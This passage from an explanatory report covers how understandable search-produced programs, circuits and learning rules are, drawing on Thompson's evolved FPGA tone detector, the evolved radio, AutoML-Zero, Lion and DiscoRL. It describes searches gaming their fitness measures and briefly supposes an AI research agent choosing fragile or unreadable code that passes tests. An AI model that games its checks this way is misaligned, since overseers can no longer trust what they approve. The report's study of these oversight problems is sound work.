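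Both the benefit and the risk probably come from code that matters only on inputs outside the training cases, like the hidden branch in the Fibonacci example. Removing such code often helps, but sometimes the code was useful. One of the six programs that solved an exercise called Double Letters passed the new tests in its original form, but only 37 of its 100 simplified versions from one variant of the tool did. Because simplifying a program can change its behavior, an overseer who approves the simplified version should make sure that it's also the version that runs.

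Some of the code that the tools could not delete never runs. Push keeps a stack of instructions waiting to run, and programs often use the number of instructions on that stack as a numerical constant. A reader could spend an hour working out what those instructions do when only their number matters. Two versions of the tool replace them with placeholders that do nothing, which makes the program no shorter but probably easier to understand.

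### Whether small programs are easier to understand

Reducing a tree of 53,305 nodes to the 17 that matter helps a reader, but a program of 17 nodes may not be easier to understand than one of 40 that does the same thing. In many programming languages, the expression `x & (x - 1)` compares the binary digits of two numbers, and for a positive whole number x it equals zero exactly when x is a power of two. A programmer who knows the trick understands it in a second, but one who doesn't may need several minutes. A loop that halves x while it is even, then checks whether the result is 1, is several times longer, but almost anyone can follow it.

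Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, looked for a measurement that predicts whether people understand code. They took 50 methods (short named blocks of code) from ten well-known Java systems and asked 63 developers and computer science students to read up to eight each. Participants could search the web. When they indicated that they understood a method, it disappeared and they answered three questions about it: what a name in it meant, why it called another part of the same project, and why it used an outside component. The researchers compared the resulting 444 evaluations with 121 metrics, including the number of lines and branches, the length of names, the quality of the documentation and the reader's years of experience.

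None of the 121 metrics correlated significantly with perceived or actual understanding. Models that combined several metrics did better but were still too inaccurate to be useful in practice.

Length may still matter. Scalabrino and colleagues chose methods of between 30 and 70 lines, to leave out those that were trivial or too complex, and a range that narrow could hide the effect of length. But the result shows how much legibility can vary among code of similar length. On a scale from 0 to 1, based on the correctness and speed of answers, the easiest method averaged 0.74 and the hardest 0.06.

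They also give an example of code that is short, tidy and still hard to understand. Its four lines fetch a website's cookies, log them and attach them to a request. The names are clear, and the code would score well on any readability formula. But a reader who has never used the library cannot tell whether the function that fetches the cookies might return nothing, raise an error or change something elsewhere. The four lines don't contain this information, so shortening them would not help.

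Readers can also be wrong about whether they have understood code. Two participants said they understood the method that took longest to read, then got most of the questions wrong. An overseer who makes the same mistake might confidently approve a faulty change.

Better evidence exists for a metric that measures structure instead of length. The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017. The metric adds a point for each break in a program's straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and further points when one is nested inside another. A loop with a condition inside it scores 3, one for the loop and two for the nested condition. A switch statement, which selects among alternatives, scores only 1, however many alternatives it has. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*,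 collected data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations, and calculated the metric's correlation with each measure of understanding. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Measure of understanding | Studies | Pieces of code | Combined correlation | Range across results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
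| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People took longer over code with a higher score and found it harder, but they answered questions about it almost as well. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensate for difficult code by spending more time on it. An overseer with 500 changes to approve by Friday can't do that, so the score's correlation with reading time may matter more in practice than its weak correlation with correct answers. Part of the correlation with time may reflect length, though, since code with more branches usually has more lines to read.

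A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in average reading time unexplained, and the correlations in individual studies range from almost zero to nearly perfect. Other metrics have done worse when researchers repeated a study. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (2025) used the same code as an earlier experiment that had linked some characteristics of code to understandability. The replication tested undergraduates in a different country instead of master's students, and it did not find the link.

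Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, came closest to testing the assumption behind parsimony pressure. They generated 1,000 random mathematical formulas and used them to write an online quiz, which 334 people took. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half were about a formula's output, such as its approximate value for given inputs, and half were about its behaviour as one variable changed, such as whether it was always defined. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted a simple equation to the results:

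interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Non-arithmetic operations are functions such as sines and square roots, and a nesting is one of these directly inside another. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points (0.4 for two extra nodes and 0.5 for one operation), while putting a sine directly inside a square root lowers it by 8.6. By this estimate, a person would rather read nine more additions than one nested sine, although a penalty on size would be smaller for the sine.

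Virgolin and colleagues then used the equation in genetic programming. On 13 problems, they evolved formulas that traded accuracy against either the learned score or size. The formulas evolved with the learned score were usually longer but had fewer non-arithmetic operations. On 12 of the 13 problems, the more accurate of these formulas also fitted the training data significantly better than their counterparts evolved for size. Selecting for small size therefore produced dense formulas that were less accurate and, if the equation is right, harder to read.

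The equation is rough, since it is based on 73 data points and explains about half of the variation between them. The quiz used only small formulas, so the small coefficient for size may be misleading for larger ones. Nobody has asked people to interpret a formula of 5,000 nodes, for example. The researchers also judged the evolved formulas by looking at them and did not test them on new readers.

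A search could use a good measure of understandability as a fitness function and optimise for it directly. Scalabrino and colleagues mention this as one possible use, in tools that search for clearer ways to rewrite existing code. But a search is likely to exploit any gap between the measure and actual understandability. Cognitive complexity gives the loop that tests for powers of two a score of 1 and the bit trick `x & (x - 1)` a score of 0, so a search that minimised it would pick the trick. A search with a size penalty would pick it too, as might an AI research agent told to keep its code short.

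### Readability of AI-written code

Claims about the readability of AI-written code often depend on the same metrics. Atlassian (2025), a software company, compared human code with code from its own agent, which used the language model GPT-4, on 144 real tasks and 250 files in six programming languages. It found little difference. The agent's code was slightly longer and a little less maintainable in TypeScript and Python, and about equal to the human code in Java, Kotlin, Go and Scala.

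But Atlassian measured readability for this comparison without anyone reading the code. It used the number of lines, the share of comments, the number of branches and several formulas that count operators and names. Scalabrino and colleagues had found that some of these metrics did not predict understanding. The result is fairly good evidence that the agent's code was not bloated like that of genetic programming, in which a program can be a hundred times longer than necessary, but weak evidence that a colleague could find a fault in it as quickly as in a person's code. GPT-4 is also far behind the models that write code in late 2026.

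Atlassian also surveyed 118 software practitioners, of whom 39% thought code from language models was more readable than human code and 34% thought it was about the same. Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code similarly in mid-2026. These opinions deserve some weight because they come from people who work with the code. But the participants who misjudged the Java methods were also confident they had understood them. A more convincing test would be to give people AI-written and human-written solutions to the same task, without telling them which was which, and measure how long they took to find a fault in each.

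## Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked only on its own chip

A bloated multiplexer program may take hours to read, but its text determines what it does, so it gives the same answers on any computer. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit whose complete design was short but did not by itself determine how the circuit behaved.

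### Evolution on a real chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that people can rewire after it leaves the factory. It has a grid of small cells containing electronic switches, and memory on the chip stores the switch settings. Some settings determine which logical operation a cell performs, such as AND or OR, and others determine which neighbouring cells it takes signals from. Loading a different file of settings turns the same chip into a different circuit.

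*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment on the Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 64 × 64 cells. The evolutionary search could change only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. The settings for those 100 cells took 1,800 bits, about as much data as two sentences of English.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no components outside the chip and no clock, which is a regular timing pulse. A clock would have made the task easy because the circuit could have counted ticks while the input stayed high. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

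The search followed the same cycle as genetic programming, but it bred bit strings instead of program trees and tested every candidate on the chip itself. A desktop computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the chip and fed the resulting circuit ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each tone. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings were children of parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string.

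The fitness formula was:

fitness = 1/10 × |k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz tones)|

The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them so that circuits that just copied their input to their output would score zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, had failed. The formula above rewards very small improvements.

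The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 1,400, the best output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks, and studied the best circuit of that generation. Its behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time.

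### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson first traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. A program then searched for cells the circuit could do without. It picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its output at 0 or 1) and measured the circuit's fitness again. If the fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another.

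Clamping any one cell in the top left corner did too little damage for this automatic test to detect, but clamping all the cells there did obvious damage. Thompson had to check these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

In the end, 32 cells mattered, including some with no path to the output, which Thompson shaded grey in the diagram. Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though that cell didn't send its own result anywhere.

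The circuit's behavior also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31°C. At 31°C the output was steadily high for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for any below 1.6 kHz, so the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones were both well within the limits. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The limits shifted enough that the output flickered at 10 kHz when the chip was hot and at 1 kHz when it was cold. The circuit had no clock, so its timing came only from how its components responded, which depends on temperature.

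Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had scored best lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect behaviour.

### How much Thompson and Layzell explained

Thompson and Layzell (1999) went much further in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*. They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and drew the logic diagram, which contained loops where a gate's output travels back to its own input. Digital designers allow such loops only under the control of a clock or similar coordination. But the diagram showed that a high input breaks the loops in two of the circuit's three parts, and all the gates there settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. The third part, which produces the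 output, also stays constant while the input is high.

The output changes only immediately after the input falls, and it depends on how long the input was high, which is 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone. The circuit settles on the right output within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. It therefore measures the length of a period during which none of its gates is active.

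Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they tested it in several ways. Power consumption dropped to its idle level while the input was high. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity in any of the loops. They also used two cells to build a detector for very short pulses, and it detected none.

They then simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances (small, unintended stores of charge), and also built it out of separate chips. Neither version could tell the tones apart.

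Then they went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which had not responded. The mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. According to the rules of digital logic, the two circuits should have behaved the same way.

Thompson and Layzell could eventually explain most of the mechanism. When the input falls, one part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other two parts turn that difference into a steady output, and a simulation of this step worked. The grey cells sit on or beside the wires that carry the crucial signals, and they affect the delays on those wires. Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the chip retained the length of the pulse while none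 of its gates were switching. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged, but could not confirm it.

An engineer might care more about whether the circuit could suddenly misbehave after a month. The fitness tests lasted five seconds each, so they could not rule this out. Thompson and Layzell concluded from their analysis that it was very unlikely, because the circuit returns to the same logic state every time the input goes high, which gives it little chance to drift. They could therefore answer an important question about reliability without fully understanding the mechanism.

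### A complete design that did not determine behaviour

The 1,800 bits specified every cell's operation and every connection, and anyone could load them onto another chip. But they did not determine the circuit's behaviour, because the search had used physical properties of the chip that the bits did not describe.

The digital description is enough for ordinary designs because engineers follow rules that ensure it is. A logic gate is a high-gain amplifier, and its voltage passes through intermediate values before settling at high or low. Engineers use a clock to make the rest of the circuit wait until the voltage has settled, and the manufacturer guarantees that the gates will then behave like ideal ones within a stated range of conditions. Thompson deliberately left these rules out, so the guarantee did not apply.

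This circuit was opaque in a different way from a bloated program. Its grey cells affected its behaviour although they looked inactive, the reverse of introns, which look functional but have no effect. Trimming a bloated program leaves the part that matters. Trimming this circuit from 100 cells to 32 made the analysis easier, but no amount of reading would have revealed the timing mechanism, and a tool that deleted every cell without a path to the output would have damaged the circuit. A size penalty might even have made the circuit harder to understand, because it seems to have been small partly through using physical effects in place of the extra parts that a conventional design would need.

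Software can depend on unstated conditions in a similar way. Suppose an AI agent tries thousands of variants of a training program on one machine and keeps the fastest. In that variant, one process saves the weights and another reads them without waiting for the save to finish. Every test passes because the save always finishes in time on that machine. It might not finish in time on a machine with a slower disk, but nothing in the code mentions disk speed.

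Popular versions of the story exaggerate several points. The circuit is often said to fail on every chip but its own, and Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, describes it as not portable even to another area of the same chip. Moving it to another area reduced its performance by about 7%, and Thompson and Layzell write only that performance was "degraded" on another chip of the same model. The magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicone* describes the task as apparently impossible for a human designer, but Thompson considered it trivially easy with a clock or a few external components. The desktop computer held and bred the population, and the chip held one candidate at a time, though Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* describes the candidates bumping together inside the chip. Retellings also tend to explain the grey cells by electromagnetic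 coupling. Thompson suggested this as one possibility in 1996, but the later analysis points to signal delays.

### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell found another example with different hardware, a board on which programmable switches could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, and Layzell provided none. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so he also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was:

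fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output over 20 samples, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies sampled, f_target is 25 kHz and k is a constant. The samples covered only 2 milliseconds, so any strong signal that stayed near 25 kHz for that long would score well.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably, and someone who looked only at the scores would have taken them for oscillators. These circuits appeared to be amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch that barely drained the faint signal.

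Other circuits depended on their surroundings in even less predictable ways. In earlier experiments, Layzell attached an oscilloscope to observe the circuits, and some used it as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after being reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the same order. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency of a typical circuit by as much as 30%.

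### Attempts on modern chips

Work on FPGAs of this kind largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the chip family Thompson had used. Its file format was public, while manufacturers of later chips kept theirs secret or encrypted. In 2015 hobbyists and researchers presented a full description of the format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, after reverse-engineering it. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used this description to resume the experiments in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021).

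The researchers first loaded a hand-made oscillator without a clock onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to zero. After they refrigerated the chip, it produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

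These failures are more drastic than the ones Thompson reported, but the two aren't directly comparable because the task was different and the evolved oscillator was unsteady even on its own chip, where its frequency could miss the target by 100 Hz. In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still working to repeat the tone experiment, which takes much longer to run.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to test candidates under more conditions. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), Thompson took the final population from the tone experiment and evolved it further on five chips. According to Gordon and Bentley, he kept the chips at the extremes of a range of conditions that included temperature, power supply and position on the chip, and some robustness emerged in four out of five cases. This takes more equipment, but not necessarily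 more time, because the chips can run in parallel. It also gives no assurance about conditions that nobody thought to include, such as a soldering iron on the next bench.

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) tested circuits on several chips and provided a clock that the circuits could use or ignore. According to Silva and Floriano (2009), in a set of student slides about the experiment titled *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, each candidate was tested on four chips and only its lowest score counted. A candidate that scored 0.98 on three chips and 0.40 on the fourth would get 0.40, so tricks that worked on only some of the chips gave it no advantage.

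The evolved circuit used the clock. Gordon and Bentley report that a digital simulation of it behaved exactly like the physical circuit, so this time the design file did determine the behaviour. Being able to predict the circuit's behaviour did not make it easy to understand. The simulation showed many brief transient signals, and Thompson suspected that people would not design digital circuits of this kind. Silva and Floriano conclude that nobody can explain exactly why the circuit works.

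Designers can also require a clock, or forbid the feedback loops that make timing matter. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved a 6-multiplexer from simple logic gates without feedback loops. Its final output could not depend on the speed of any gate, so it would be the same in simulation and on any working chip. But a circuit built this way has no memory, so forbidding feedback would exclude almost anything that has to measure time, including a tone detector. Requiring a clock is less restrictive, but it can also reduce performance. Thompson had earlier evolved a robot controller, letting evolution determine which of its signals followed a clock. The resulting controller used both clocked and unclocked signals, and Gordon and Bentley write that a fully clocked one with so few parts could not have produced the same behaviour. Bird and Layzell accept that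 constraints make evolved circuits more transparent, but point out that constraints also rule out unconventional designs, such as new kinds of sensor.

A circuit evolved entirely in simulation can't come to depend on an oscilloscope or a nearby computer, but the search can exploit flaws in the simulator instead. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, which allowed currents far too high for real components. Gordon and Bentley report that the circuits could not be built for reasons like this. The simulated temperature was also fixed at 27°C, so the search did not favour circuits that would work at 35°C.

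Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the reverse problem, with circuits that worked in hardware but sometimes failed in simulation. They began testing some of each generation's circuits on a chip and the rest in a simulator, which favours designs that work in both. But the search then tends to reject circuits that rely on physical effects missing from the simulator, even if they work well on the chip.

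## Training algorithms and network architectures found by automated search

Automated search can also produce parts of an AI system, including the code that trains it. This code depends far less on the computer that runs it than Thompson's circuit did on its chip. In several cases researchers published what the search produced along with their attempts to explain it, so outsiders can see how much of the result the explanations account for.

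### Learning algorithms evolved from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve entire machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate program has three functions. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn adjusts the memory once the right answer is known. All three start empty, and the search can fill them with about 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. The search uses genetic programming with mutation but not crossover, and it discards the oldest program in each cycle.

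Good programs are rare in such an open search. Even for a simple linear prediction task, only about one random program in 10 million beat the standard method. Evolution still produced small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. The best evolved program correctly classified 84.1% of tiny photographs of two kinds of object, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

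The raw code was hard to interpret, so the researchers first used software to remove instructions that had no effect. They then looked for pieces of code that recurred in independent runs, deleted them to see whether performance fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose. This method worked well when the code resembled a known technique. For example, 8 of 30 runs with only 80 training examples evolved a step that adds random noise, which is a familiar way to stop a network from memorising its data. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples evolved this step.

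In another case, Real and colleagues found a pattern they could not explain. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from the average of the network's own weights. None of the 30 control runs did.

The best program also contained a trick whose purpose a reader could not work out from its three functions without seeing the loop that calls them. The program keeps a running sum of all the weights it has had. At the end of Predict it replaces the current weights with this sum, and at the start of Learn it puts the current weights back. During training the two functions alternate, so the swap has no effect. During testing Learn never runs, so from the second test example onwards the program predicts with the sum, which works much like an average over all of training.

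Some evolved expressions worked only by coincidence. A program might set its learning rate to v2 · v2, the product of a vector with itself, because that happened to give a good value on the training tasks. On a new task the product could be far too large. The researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with constants they could tune.

### How people simplified Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, applied a similar search to the optimiser, the part of the training code that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Each weight's gradient measures how quickly the network's error rises as that weight increases. The search started from AdamW, the standard optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square.

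Each run took about 72 hours on 100 chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The researchers tested the most promising ones on progressively larger tasks. One of the winners was this program, shown here with shorter names and rounded constants:

```
 1   g = clip(g, lr)
 2   m = clip(m, lr)             *
 3   a = sqrt(0.6271)            *
 4   b = sign(v)                 *
 5   b = v - v                   *
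 6   g = arcsin(g)
 7   m = interp(g, v, 0.9)
 8   c = m * m
 9   v = interp(g, m, 1.1091)
10   a = tanh(a)                 *
11   lr = lr * 0.000217
12   update = m * lr
13   c = sqrt(c)
14   update = update / c
15   wd = lr * 0.4602
16   c = square(c)               *
17   wd = wd * w
18   m = cosh(update)
19   lr = tan(1.4572)            *
20   update = update + wd
21   lr = cos(a)                 *
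     return update, m, v
```

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient, lr is the learning rate, and m and v are two values that the program carries from one step to the next. The function clip(x, y) shrinks x if its overall size exceeds y, and interp(x, y, a) is the weighted average (1 − a)x + ay.

The asterisks mark eight statements that cannot affect any of the three returned values. For instance, line 21 sets lr after its last use, and lines 3 and 10 only contribute to line 21. The backward pass described earlier for linear programs finds all eight. By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a typical program were redundant, so this program had a smaller share than most. Chen and colleagues left such statements in during the search because each mutation changes only one statement, and a redundant statement can be a step towards a larger change.

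People did the rest of the simplification, and most of it required some understanding of the program:

- Line 18 survives the backward pass because the function returns m. But the next call overwrites m at line 7 without having used it, so the line is useless.
- Lines 8, 13 and 14 divide m by the square root of m². If m is −0.3, its square is 0.09, the root is 0.3, and the result is −1. Apart from the scaling by lr, the three lines just compute the sign of m.
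- Lines 7 and 9 update v in two stages. Substituting one into the other gives a single weighted average of the old v and the gradient, so the program needs only one stored value instead of two.
- Lines 1 and 6 do affect the result. Chen and colleagues removed them because they saw no drop in quality. The arcsine of a small number is almost the number itself (0.1002 for 0.1), so line 6 probably did little.

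They called the resulting optimiser Lion. At step t, with gradient g, stored momentum m and weights θ, it computes:

c_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η (sign(c_t) + λ θ_(t−1))

m_t = β₂ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t

The learning rate is η, λ sets how strongly the weights shrink towards zero (weight decay), and β₁ and β₂ default to 0.9 and 0.99. Suppose one weight has a momentum of −0.01 and a new gradient of 0.2. Then c = 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.011, which is positive, so Lion lowers the weight by η, apart from the decay. A gradient of 20 would lower it by the same amount. With the gradient of 0.2, the momentum becomes −0.0079, still negative because one such gradient has little effect on the longer average.

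Lion differs slightly from the program that evolved, so an explanation of Lion does not automatically explain that program. Chen and colleagues give β₂ as about 0.99, the product of 0.9 and 1.1. But line 9 of the evolved program contains 1.1091, and 0.9 × 1.1091 is 0.998. An average with a factor of 0.99 covers roughly the last 100 steps, while one with 0.998 covers more than 500. The difference does not undermine their results, because they tested Lion itself at length. For language models, they changed the two constants again, to 0.95 and 0.98.

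### What people understood about Lion, and when

Anyone who knows some algebra can follow Lion's three lines, but Chen and colleagues offered only tentative explanations of why they train networks well. They suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which makes the network less likely to fit accidents of its training data. As evidence, they reported that an image classifier had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but classified more new images correctly (77.4% against 75.5%). When they added random noise to the trained weights, the error rose to 3.74 with AdamW and to only 1.37 with Lion. Lion had therefore found a solution that was less sensitive to small changes, though these results show less about how it found that solution.

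They also tested whether Lion needed both averages. In one comparison on a smaller classifier, Lion reached 79.5% accuracy, AdamW reached 78.9%, and two versions of Lion with only one average each reached 78.2%.

Mathematicians later explained more of how Lion works. The second formula implies a limit on the size of every weight, although none of the algorithm's three lines mentions one. Each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ and then moves it by at most η. If a weight is exactly 1/λ, the shrinkage subtracts η and the sign can add back at most η, so the weight cannot exceed 1/λ. With a decay of 1, every weight that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. Lion therefore minimises the error subject to this limit, a view that *LionMuon* (2026) sets out and builds on.

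Showing that Lion reaches a minimum at all is harder. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) points out that the error does not have to fall at every step, so the proof follows a combination of the error and the momentum, which does keep falling. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) gave the first rigorous guarantee for the case in which the limit on the weights plays no part, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extended the guarantees to training in which a few gradients are extremely large. Google was already using Lion in its search advertising system by 2023, before these guarantees existed. Algorithms that people invent are also often used before they have such guarantees.

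Lion has had mixed success since. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) notes that Lion's developers, Chen and colleagues, found it better than AdamW for language models, while the developers of a rival optimiser, Sophia, found it slightly worse. Researchers may tune their own method better than its competitors. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Lion benefits from large batches, and that many methods that beat AdamW in short runs lose some of their lead in longer ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) still counts Lion among widely adopted baselines.

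Much recent work on optimisers has moved to methods that treat a layer's weights as a matrix. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of these, SOAP and Muon, consistently beat AdamW on models with billions of weights. *LionMuon* still uses Lion's sign step, alternating it with Muon's, and the search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at sign-based updates. Other researchers could reuse Lion's step because Lion is a formula they could break into parts.

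### Learning rules that are neural networks

A search can also produce a rule that nobody can write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it receives. People usually write the learning rule by hand. The DQN algorithm, for instance, trains a network to predict future reward. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) showed that a system could learn such a rule from simple environments, including what to use in place of predictions of future reward.

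Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, scaled the idea up in work published in *Nature*. Their rule, DiscoRL, is itself a neural network. The system discovers it like this:

1. The rule network starts with random weights, and many agents each start to play a game.
2. Each agent outputs probabilities for its possible actions, together with a list of extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
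3. The rule network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for all these outputs. The agent adjusts its own weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The system measures how well the agents now play, and works backwards through their updates to calculate how each weight in the rule network should change.
5. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the rule network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

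The first version of DiscoRL, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Disco103 learned from 103 games and other environments. This took about 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperforms many existing algorithms, works in environments it has never encountered, and improves as the number and variety of training environments grow.

An independent test was less favourable, though it was also much smaller. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN on six tasks. Disco103 did better on two, including Qbert, where its average score was 874 against DQN's 409. It did worse on the other four, including Breakout, where it scored 1.6 against 9.2. The agents received short lists of numbers instead of images and had only 4 million steps to learn, conditions quite unlike those in which DiscoRL was developed. The result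 is therefore weak evidence about DiscoRL at full scale. It does show that the rule's performance can vary a great deal in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody could have predicted from reading the rule which games would go badly.

Oh and colleagues examined what the extra predictions represented. Some carried information about the moderately near future, such as upcoming large rewards or how undecided the agent would be about its actions. This finding is informative because conventional algorithms do not usually predict such things, but knowing what a prediction correlates with only partly explains how the rule uses it. An overseer can trace the effect of each of Lion's four settings. By comparison, according to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), one component of DiscoRL has 256 recurrent units, and the connections among those units alone require at least 65,536 weights.

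The rule also has a memory that persists throughout an agent's training. Two agents with the same recent experience could therefore receive different updates because their earlier histories differed. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* describes experiments that test this effect by resetting the memory to zero after every update, freezing it at a chosen moment, or replacing it with the memory from another agent's training. Although all the released rule's weights are public, researchers still have to run experiments to learn how it behaves.

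### A learned function replaced by a formula

A learned rule can be much easier to understand if people limit what it has to learn. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, fixed most of a reinforcement learning algorithm by hand and let a neural network supply one piece. They worked within a framework called mirror learning, in which an agent changes its behaviour to maximise:

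expected value of its actions − drift

A drift function penalises an agent for moving too far from its previous behaviour in one update. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains that if the function meets certain conditions, the agent is proven to keep improving. PPO, a popular hand-written algorithm, corresponds to one such function. Lu and colleagues built a network that meets the conditions whatever its weights are, and trained it on a single task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot called Ant.

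The inputs to the network all derive from two numbers. One is r, the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The other is A, the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the action turned out. A function of two numbers is easy to plot, so the researchers could look at its whole shape. They then wrote a formula with the same main features:

- if A ≥ 0, drift = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2))
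- if A < 0, drift = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r / 0.6))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The algorithm that uses this formula is called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). The table compares how strongly PPO and DPO push the agent to keep changing an action's probability, where 1 is full strength. The PPO figures use its usual setting, which stops the push after a change of 20%.

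| Action turned out | Advantage A | Ratio r | Push under PPO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Better than expected | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Better than expected | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Worse than expected | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 |
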